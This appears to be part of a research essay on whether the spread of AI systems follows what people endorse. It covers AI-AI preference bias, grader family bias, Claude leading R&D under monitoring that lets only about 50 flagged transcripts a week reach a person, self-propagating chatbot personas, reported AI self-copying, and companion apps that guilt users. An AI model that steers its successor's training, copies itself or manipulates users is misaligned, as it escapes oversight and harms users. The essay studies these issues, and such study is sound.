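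An AI model can also change what people express without being asked to persuade anyone. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked a small open model from Google to improve people's social media posts. The edits shifted the posts' stance on every topic tested, toward supporting the subject in every case except atheism. Changing a post doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind, but readers see the altered stance even if the author only wanted better grammar.

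### AI assistants that prefer AI prose

When people let AI choose for them, its biases can affect what spreads even if nobody's preferences change. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested five language models. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had the models write their own versions. For each item, a model read a human description and an AI description and recommended one, as a shopper's assistant might. The researchers repeated each comparison with the order reversed, because some models tend to pick whichever text comes first.

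For comparison, 13 research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what.

| Item | AI writer | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

For products, people clearly chose the AI versions less often than the models did, which suggests that those versions weren't simply better. But only six people judged each kind of item, and they weren't spending their own money. Laurito and colleagues call the human comparison preliminary. The models are also old, and newer ones may choose differently.

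The AI system that could spread through this bias is the seller's writing tool. Suppose two sellers offer the same kettle, one with a human description and one with a description by GPT-4. If a share s of customers leave the choice to an assistant, and the product figures hold, the AI description wins this share of the orders:

0.36 · (1 − s) + 0.89 · s

It passes one half when s reaches about 0.26, so once just over a quarter of customers delegate, a seller does better with the AI description, even though most people who read both descriptions would choose the other one. Laurito and colleagues worry that sellers and job applicants would then have to pay for AI writing to avoid discrimination. They also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents deal mostly with one another and gradually push people out of the economy.

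If each model favoured its own writing, rather than AI writing in general, a writing tool would gain most where models from its own lineage did the buying. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data from Laurito and colleagues to test for such a preference. After allowing for how attractive each writer's text was to every model, and for how much each model liked AI text overall, he found that the remaining preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, small enough to be chance. A preference of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the data.

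Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he acknowledges that the result bears on its business. His figures come from public data, so others can check them. If customers' assistants shared a taste, a seller could use one text for all of them, which would help AI writing tools in general.

### When models grade their relatives

Developers also use language models to grade other models, which brings AI choosers closer to deciding which AI systems leave descendants. Studies of whether these graders are fair have had mixed results. In the studies that Żatuchin reviews, Yang and colleagues gave 20 models pairs of equally good answers, and found that eight of the models favoured their own answers and nine leaned against them. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that strong models that favoured their own answers to checkable questions did so mostly because those answers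 were right.

Bias towards models from the same family looks more consistent. Awuni and colleagues never let a model grade its own work, and found that models still raised the scores of others from the same family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. A study of answers to clinical questions found increases of 6.6 points within the GPT family and 11.5 within Gemma. Żatuchin found no such effect in the data from Laurito and colleagues, but those data included only one pair of models from the same company.

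Small advantages can accumulate if developers rely on a grader to choose which versions to copy. Suppose the grader passes versions from its own model family 55% of the time and equally good versions from other families 45% of the time. If the population starts evenly split, the grader's family will make up about 88% of it after ten rounds, even though nobody wanted that family to win. A developer could prevent this by using graders from several families or by having people check a sample of the results. These studies measured scores, not how often developers choose what to copy by scores alone.

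### How much of Claude's development Claude leads

AI now does much of the work of building AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026, as Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic says Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area it measured. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a fully autonomous AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

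These are Anthropic's own figures, and Claude helped produce them. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how the tasks had been done, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had automated them. Given what other researchers have found about models grading related models, an independent check would be valuable.

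Supervision can also involve little human review. About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors checked all their actions and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a person. This monitoring was for dangerous behaviour, so the figures don't show how carefully staff examine Claude's research. But The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. Where review is a bottleneck, a developer can move faster by reviewing less.

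Suppose Claude compares two ways to train its successor. A researcher sets the goal and approves the winner, but Claude may decide which variants to try, which tests to run and which results to put in the summary. Those decisions can affect what the successor inherits. The public figures don't measure how often this happens, since many of the tasks Claude leads may not involve choosing between models.

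### Whether delegated choice is still human choice

A choice can still be a person's own when they delegate it. A driver who tells a broker to find the cheapest policy that covers her car has effectively chosen that policy. If she had asked for the best cover instead, she would have got a different one.

Asking what would have happened if the person had wanted something else gives a mixed answer for a shopping assistant. If its owner had asked for a quieter kettle, she would presumably have received one. But her wishes didn't affect the assistant's leaning towards AI-written descriptions, because she didn't know about it. Her preferences explain why she has a quiet kettle, but not why the order went to the seller with the writing tool.

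A defender of the reduction claim can correctly answer that the user chose to use the assistant, but this explains only why an AI did the choosing.

If the owner learned about the assistant's leaning, she could tell it to compare only prices and specifications, or switch to another assistant. A company with many AI agents has more power to correct them than she does, but also far more decisions to check. A delegated choice is a human one to the extent that people can discover what their delegates favour and overrule it. By that standard, whether an assistant carries out a customer's wishes or replaces them with its own leanings may depend on the customer.

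### Personas that users pass on

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a disputed report, describes AI behaviour that spreads because users pass it on. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Many belonged to people who believed they had "awakened" a chatbot. These chatbots had taken on personas that claimed to be aware and often talked about spirals and recursion.

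Users posted on behalf of these personas. Some shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others made "spores", records of one persona that let it continue elsewhere, sometimes on another company's model. Many published manifestos that the AI had written, often with the stated aim of getting its ideas into the training data of later models. A persona could therefore be copied through prompts, and perhaps influence later models through training, while the company that made the original model did nothing to promote it.

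Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. Most cases had begun with GPT-4o. The rise came before the sycophantic update later that month, so she suspects an update from 27 March instead. When she tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, about half produced the right sort of persona.

Seeds differ, people copy them, and some may work better than others, so selection could act on them. But Lopez didn't count how often people reposted each seed, so we don't know whether the more persuasive ones became more common. Her search could find only people who posted, so it missed anyone who met such a persona and closed the window without posting about it. She says it is still unclear what she was looking at. She considers many cases benign, but thinks most are parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforce their users' false beliefs.

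A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, observes that talk of parasites had so far been fairly descriptive, and asks what it would predict. Boudry, discussing AI that escapes human control, notes that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal over time. This suggests that, if the comparison holds, personas that leave their users well enough to keep posting should outlast those that ruin their users' lives. Tracking the accounts for a few years could test this prediction.

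The users' behaviour also has a more ordinary explanation. Someone who believes that a persona is conscious and in danger may spread its prompts out of kindness. If the persona is not conscious, this is misguided altruism, and the comparison with parasites adds little. Some of Lopez's observations suggest that users already had the interests they share with their personas. She lists an interest in mysticism among the strongest predictors, and says that personas opposed to the spiral creed seem only to mirror their users' views.

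On either explanation, a person posts each prompt, but it matters where the wish to post came from. A man who shared mystical writing before he used ChatGPT is doing what he already liked doing. If months of conversation gave him the wish, he is in much the same position as Bob. Lopez reports that posts about AI almost entirely replaced the accounts' earlier interests. This looks like a change in what people wanted, but she was searching for accounts that fitted such a pattern. A fairer test would follow a random sample of chatbot users over time.

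The case also complicates Boudry's argument that deception in language models lacks the feedback that makes it useful in nature. He may be right about deployed models, but a seed gets more copies if it convinces its readers. Misleading prompts could therefore evolve even if the model stayed the same.

### Which cases the reduction claim can absorb

If the reduction claim says only that human decisions cause AI to spread, it fits many of these cases, since Bob keeps watching, Alice places her order, and Lopez's users post their prompts. But the claim explains less in cases like Bob's, where the system produced his preference for it. To predict which systems will spread among people like him, a forecaster would have to study what the systems do to their users as well as what the users wanted beforehand. The claim is not weakened where people's wants came first, or where they knowingly sought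 the change, as a piano pupil does.

People's preferences can also explain delegated choices that follow the owner's instructions, but they can't explain the success of AI-written product descriptions with AI shoppers, if AI shoppers do favor them in real markets. With exactly the same customer preferences, different sellers would have won if the assistants had learned to favor different descriptions. People's preferences also can't explain why a family of models gains ground when the reason is that the grader belongs to that family.

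Müller and colleagues cite reports that AI systems have copied themselves in tests. A system that kept copying itself without permission would fall outside the claim, as computer viruses do.

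## How a divergence could be shown

Suppose a company's records show that its more flattering assistants have gained users every year. Perhaps people want flattery, or perhaps the flattering assistants were also cheaper, or the company advertised them more. To show that flattery makes assistants spread more than users would endorse on reflection, researchers have to exclude explanations like these. They need evidence of four things:

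- **The trait raises spread when nothing else differs.** This excludes price, speed, advertising and any other trait that usually accompanies flattery. With enough users, it also excludes luck.
- **The same people, once informed and after a delay, rank the flattering system lower.** This excludes the possibility that flattery spreads because people approve of it.
- **Later versions have the trait because it helped earlier ones spread.** This excludes a brief success that leaves no descendants. It also excludes the possibility that developers would have made every new model more flattering anyway.
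- **Somebody predicted the result in advance.** This excludes stories fitted to the data. A researcher who tests 100 traits that make no difference can expect about five to look significant by chance, and could then explain why selection favours those five.

Requiring a lower ranking is stricter than the definition of divergence. If users on reflection have no preference between two assistants and the flattering one still gains more users, it already spreads more than their endorsement explains. But a survey can also show a tie because it is too crude to detect a preference, so a clear ranking is more reliable evidence.

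### Asking people again

In a delayed re-rating, people judge an answer when they receive it and again some weeks later. For example, the user who gave a thumbs-up to an answer praising her café plan could rate it again after seeing the café's first accounts.

Repeated ratings can detect what a first-session rating misses. In a four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues assigned some participants to talk to an AI about personal matters and others to talk about politics. In the first session, the personal conversations scored 2.6 points higher for engagement than the political ones, on a 100-point scale. Averaged over the month, they scored no higher for engagement and about 4 points lower for helpfulness.

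Re-rating can also produce a decline that isn't real. If researchers ask again only about answers that received top marks, the second ratings will be lower on average even if nobody has changed their mind, because some of the first marks were high by chance. People who have stopped using an assistant may not reply, which would make the remaining ratings too favourable. Researchers would do better to ask everyone about both versions of an assistant and compare how far each version's ratings fall.

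When people judge an assistant after a delay, it has also had time to change what they prefer. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, some about personal topics and others about impersonal or freely chosen ones. The researchers concluded that emotional support from AI was better only when people chose it, but that it shifted their preferences even when they hadn't. A high rating after four weeks could therefore reflect approval or a preference that the conversations created. Asking a comparable group before they start would reveal such a shift but, as in Bob's case, couldn't settle whose judgement counts.

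### Telling people what they are using

Researchers can tell people what a system does and let them choose again. This matters for sycophancy because many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described an assistant as objective when it was only taking their side.

How researchers describe an assistant can decide the result. People will be more inclined to reject an assistant described as "told to flatter you" than the same assistant described as "told to be supportive". Researchers could instead show people how each version answers their own past questions, which gives them much the same information with less steering.

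People may also give the answer that sounds sensible and then carry on as before. Their choice is more informative if it has a consequence, such as receiving only the version they pick for the next three months.

### Paying for limits on one's own use

Someone who expects to use an app more than she wants to may be willing to pay for a way to limit herself. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used this idea to estimate how much social media use comes from self-control problems. They recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment ran from March to July 2020 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

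A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app, and any change took effect only the next day. They had no financial incentive to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the experiment ended. Their average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. To measure how much they valued the limits, the researchers asked them to choose between keeping the limits for three weeks and giving them up for various sums of money. On average, participants would forgo $4.20 to keep them.

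A separate random group was paid to use the apps less for three weeks and cut their use by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, they used the apps 19 minutes a day less for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, meaning that use today raises the desire to use the apps later.

Habit makes a small temptation more important. As a simplified illustration, suppose that each extra minute of daily use eventually creates demand for another h minutes. A temptation that directly adds 22 minutes a day then adds this much in the long run:

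22 + 22h + 22h² + … = 22 / (1 − h)

If h is 0.54, the total is about 48 minutes, or 31% of the participants' original use. Allcott and colleagues reach the same figure with their fuller model.

The 22 minutes come directly from the experiment, while the 31% also depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. Allcott and colleagues also caution that their volunteers did not represent American adults in general, that the study took place early in the pandemic, and that their surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their own ideal. They expect the limits would have had less effect without this help. The help may also partly explain why so many of their participants used limits when only about 0.1% of a betting firm's users locked their accounts each week.

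Carrera and colleagues have shown that people may accept commitment devices to please a researcher, or because they choose carelessly. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept resetting and obeying their app limits for 12 weeks, and that people who used the limits also tended to report more addiction. This is a good reply for the limits themselves. Willingness to pay can understate the problem, since people who don't notice that they overuse an app won't pay to stop. The control group did underestimate its future use, by about six minutes a day.

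The experiment is strong evidence that people use these apps more than they would choose in advance, but it doesn't show which trait is responsible, because the researchers didn't change the apps. The developer of an AI companion could run a similar test by letting users pay at noon to be cut off at bedtime. If users of a version that pleads with them to stay paid more for the cut-off than users of a version that says goodnight, the pleading would be a plausible cause.

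A comparison like this also helps avoid treating every habit as a sign of something wrong with AI. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had been more habit-forming than the AI companion.

### Taking the assistant away

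Researchers can also pay a random group to stop using a product and see how their lives change. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants, so people couldn't easily switch to another.

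The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by about 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's scores typically differ), which is a small effect. They also saw other people in person more often. Their mood, broader wellbeing and working hours did not change significantly. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done, so the loss of a companion is unlikely to be the main explanation. In written comments, nearly 8% of the 14-day group mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI.

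The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent with it each day. Hours of use may therefore be a poor guide to how an assistant affects someone.

Everyone in the study was willing to give up AI for $40 a week. People who would have demanded more may get more from their assistants or be more attached to them, and their results could differ in either direction. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still less lonely, but 29% of participants didn't answer the follow-up survey. The 14-day group also reported using AI less than the others did, but usage records from participants who shared them showed no significant difference, so people's accounts of their own use need checking.

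Withdrawal measures effects on people's lives, not what they endorse. A user who learned of these results might accept a little more loneliness in exchange for help with her work. Researchers could ask participants at the end whether they want the assistant back, but they would need to specify whether everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn and colleagues found that students valued social media apps while others used them but would have preferred that nobody did.

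To learn about one trait of an assistant, researchers have to leave its other traits in place. Taking away the whole assistant removes its flattery, its memory and its knowledge of tax law together.

### One product in two versions

The best way to test whether a trait raises spread is to randomly assign people to two versions of the same product, as companies do in A/B tests. Suppose a developer gives 10,000 users an assistant that ends each conversation by offering something more, and 10,000 others the same assistant without the offers. If 62% of the first group and 58% of the second are still active after a month, luck or differences in price or advertising are very unlikely to explain the gap.

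*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used two chatbots that differed only in their system prompts. The more sycophantic one had an additional instruction to help participants feel confident in the way they were leaning and their reasons. Each participant made some decisions after talking to one chatbot, some after talking to the other, and some without talking to either. The researchers used both GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o as the underlying model to check whether the instruction worked the same way in both.

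A single instruction can still change several traits. When Kirk and colleagues made a model seek closer relationships, its sycophancy also rose sharply. Researchers who vary flattery should check whether the flattering version also writes longer answers, sounds warmer or makes more mistakes. Otherwise they may attribute to flattery an effect that one of these other traits caused.

In the sycophancy study, conversations lasted at most four minutes and researchers assigned people to chatbots. This design suits a study of decisions but can't show which chatbot would gain more users. Companies are better placed to find out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which put emotional pressure on users who said goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty. These tactics increased engagement in a sample of the general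 population. Such pressure would be a good trait to study because a developer can remove it without changing the rest of the conversation.

Even a perfect A/B test shows only that a trait raises use. People might stay longer with an assistant that offers to do something more because they find the offers helpful, so researchers still need to ask users what they think of the offers.

### What a feed selects and what its users want

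*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm picks with what users say they want. The algorithm predicted which tweets each user would engage with, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets it would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

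The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| How much users wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm ranks their feed than when the newest tweets come first. For the feed as a whole, this is little evidence of divergence, because users also liked the algorithm's choices slightly better. The political tweets are better evidence, since the algorithm chose ones that users wanted less. But Twitter's tests compared whole feeds, so they don't show whether angry political tweets contributed to the extra time.

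The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and answering questions about roughly 20 tweets in a row may have tired participants. They answered right after reading each tweet, without learning how the algorithm worked. Their answers took more thought than a click but less than reflective endorsement requires.

Milli and colleagues registered five predictions before collecting any data, and four held up. They had expected the algorithm's tweets to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, but readers felt more of all four emotions. Their plan left open whether users would want the algorithm's tweets, so they had not predicted the negative result for political tweets. A later study would need to predict it.

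They also re-ranked the tweets by what each user had asked for. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. A system that gives people what they endorse could therefore still be bad for public debate.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the platform again after Twitter became X. They asked 715 American users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and had a language model identify the values posts expressed. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), while the values the algorithm promoted tended to go slightly against theirs (average correlation −0.15).

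The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the Republican figure was slightly positive, so the algorithm may not conflict with Republicans' values.

The researchers suggest that replies are part of the explanation. The posts people liked or shared tended to match their values, but the posts Democrats replied to tended slightly not to. The algorithm reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts that annoy them, the algorithm may learn to show them more of those posts. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this causally, and their data on what individuals liked, shared or replied to came from only 149 people.

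Session length could mislead a chatbot's developer in the same way, since an hour spent correcting the assistant's mistakes counts as much as an hour of enjoyable conversation.

### Two million models and their parents

None of these experiments follows a trait from one version of a system to the next. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) has the largest record of inheritance among AI models. It covers 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models for others to use and adapt.

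When someone adapts a model and publishes the result, its page can carry a tag that names the original. Laufer and colleagues used these tags to draw family trees. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants, and its family spanned five generations. Some other families spanned nearly 40 generations.

They then compared the published descriptions of parents and children. Three traits changed in a consistent direction:

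- **Licences became looser.** About 15% of children had a different licence from their parent. The changes tended to go from restrictive or commercial licences to more open ones, sometimes against the terms of the parent's licence.
- **Languages narrowed.** Parents with large families often listed many languages, while their descendants usually listed one or a few, most often English.
- **Documentation shrank.** The page that describes a model was on average about twice as long for the parent as for the child. About 30% of adapted models had text saying that software had generated the page automatically.

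Models adapted from the same parent also resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If the changes were random, one would expect the opposite, so developers must have tended to change the same model in similar ways.

Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that market pressures, such as demand for products in English, explain these trends. Changes between parent and child models are not enough to show selection. Suppose 50 models support many languages and 50 support only English, and each model has two children. If half the children of the multilingual models and all the children of the English-only models support only English, the English-only share rises from 50% to 75%. Selection did not cause this rise, because every model had the same number of children.

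In the Price equation, this change belongs to the term for imperfect inheritance. To find selection, researchers would need to show that English-only models have more children than comparable multilingual ones. They could look for this difference in the Hugging Face data, which include each model's downloads and recorded children. They would still have to exclude other causes, since a model from a famous company might have many children whatever languages it supports.

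The data are also limited because many developers don't record which model they started from, and changes to the website affect what they report. A licence can be read from a web page, but to study a trait like flattery, researchers would have to run the models and test their answers. They would also have to ask users what they thought, because neither downloads nor family trees record endorsement.

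### Thresholds and lineage records

Better records could come from regulation. In their 2026 letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh propose that regulators assess five things about an AI system:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting itself
- what it is under pressure to do well at, such as benchmarks, engagement or sales
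- what it can reach, such as browsers, cloud computers or robots

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools, merged models and reward models, which score answers during training. Developers would have to meet explicit conditions before release, such as preventing an agent from acquiring cloud computing or deploying itself without supervision.

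Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds, but their examples are prohibitions and required safeguards, such as independent logging and shutdown tests, and none includes a number. A regulator can check whether an agent deployed itself, but would find it harder to decide how much pressure from engagement is too much, and Rana and Singh don't explain in their letter how to measure that pressure.

Their lineage records would still help anyone looking for divergence. Recording the reward models would show what each version had learned to do well at. The records would be more useful if they also included the versions a developer rejected, each version's test results and the reason for the final choice. Researchers could then see whether flattering versions were chosen because users returned to them more often or for an unrelated reason.

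### An experiment on taking the user's side

An experiment could test one trait, an assistant's habit of telling users that they are in the right in a personal dispute. Researchers would instruct one version of the assistant to support the user's view of who was at fault, and another to give its own judgement. Before the trial, raters who didn't know which version was which would compare the two versions' answers for length, warmth and factual accuracy. If the answers differed in any of these, the researchers would revise the instructions and check again.

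The participants would be 4,500 adults who already ask an AI for advice about other people at least once a week. The researchers would randomly divide them into three groups of 1,500. If 30% dropped out, about 1,050 would remain in each group. That is enough for a 90% chance of detecting a true 55% to 45% split in preference.

The trial would last 15 weeks:

1. **Weeks 1 to 6.** Everyone uses each version for three weeks, in random order. The versions have neutral names, such as Blue and Green.
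2. **Weeks 7 to 10.** Both versions are available, and people use whichever they like. The researchers pay for completed surveys but not for conversations, so nobody has a financial reason to keep talking. They record which version each person uses more.
3. **Weeks 11 to 14.** Neither version is available.
4. **Week 15.** Everyone ranks the two versions and receives the one they prefer, free, for three months.

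One group would rank the versions in week 15 with no further information. Another would first read both instructions, see how each version answered five of their own questions, and learn how other participants' disputes had turned out after advice from each version. Comparing the two groups would show whether this information changes people's rankings beyond the effect of time.

Before using either version, the remaining group would read both instructions, see sample answers to other people's questions, and rank the versions. They would rank them again in week 15. The first rankings would show what people think before the assistant could influence them.

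After each conversation, the researchers would also ask participants whether they would act on the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) used this question in a longitudinal study of personalised chatbots. If people followed one version's advice more often, the effects of that advice on their disputes would matter more.

To test inheritance, the researchers would start 12 lineages from the same small open model. In every round, each lineage would have eight versions that varied slightly in how often they took the user's side. In six lineages, the version whose users returned most often in a week would become the parent of the next eight. In the other six, the researchers would pick the parent at random. They would use the same training method in all 12, so if training itself made models more agreeable, it would do so in both groups.

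With 100 users per version and four rounds, the six lineages selected by return visits would need 19,200 people for a week each. This would be expensive for a university but easy for a company with millions of users.

The researchers would predict that people use the agreeable version more, that informed people rank it lower, and that lineages selected by return visits become more agreeable than the lottery lineages. With 1,050 people, chance alone would rarely produce a split more uneven than 53% to 47%, so a majority would have to exceed 53% to count. They would also commit to these interpretations:

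| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| All three predictions hold | Strong evidence of divergence for this trait |
| Most people use the agreeable version, and most informed people also rank it first | Evidence against divergence, because people endorse what they use |
| Most people use the agreeable version, but informed people are evenly split | Weaker evidence of divergence, because a tie could reflect a poor measure |
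| People use both versions equally, or use the agreeable one less | Evidence against divergence, because the trait doesn't help the assistant spread |
| People use the agreeable version more and rank it lower, but all 12 lineages change equally | Users choose what they don't endorse, but there is no evidence that their choices affect later versions |

If people rejected the agreeable version before using it, then ranked it first after 15 weeks, even when fully informed, the researchers would report both rankings and would not count the result for or against divergence. People might have learned that agreement is more helpful than they expected, or the assistant might have changed what they wanted from advice. The researchers would publish this rule, the table and the exact wording of the disclosure before recruiting anyone.
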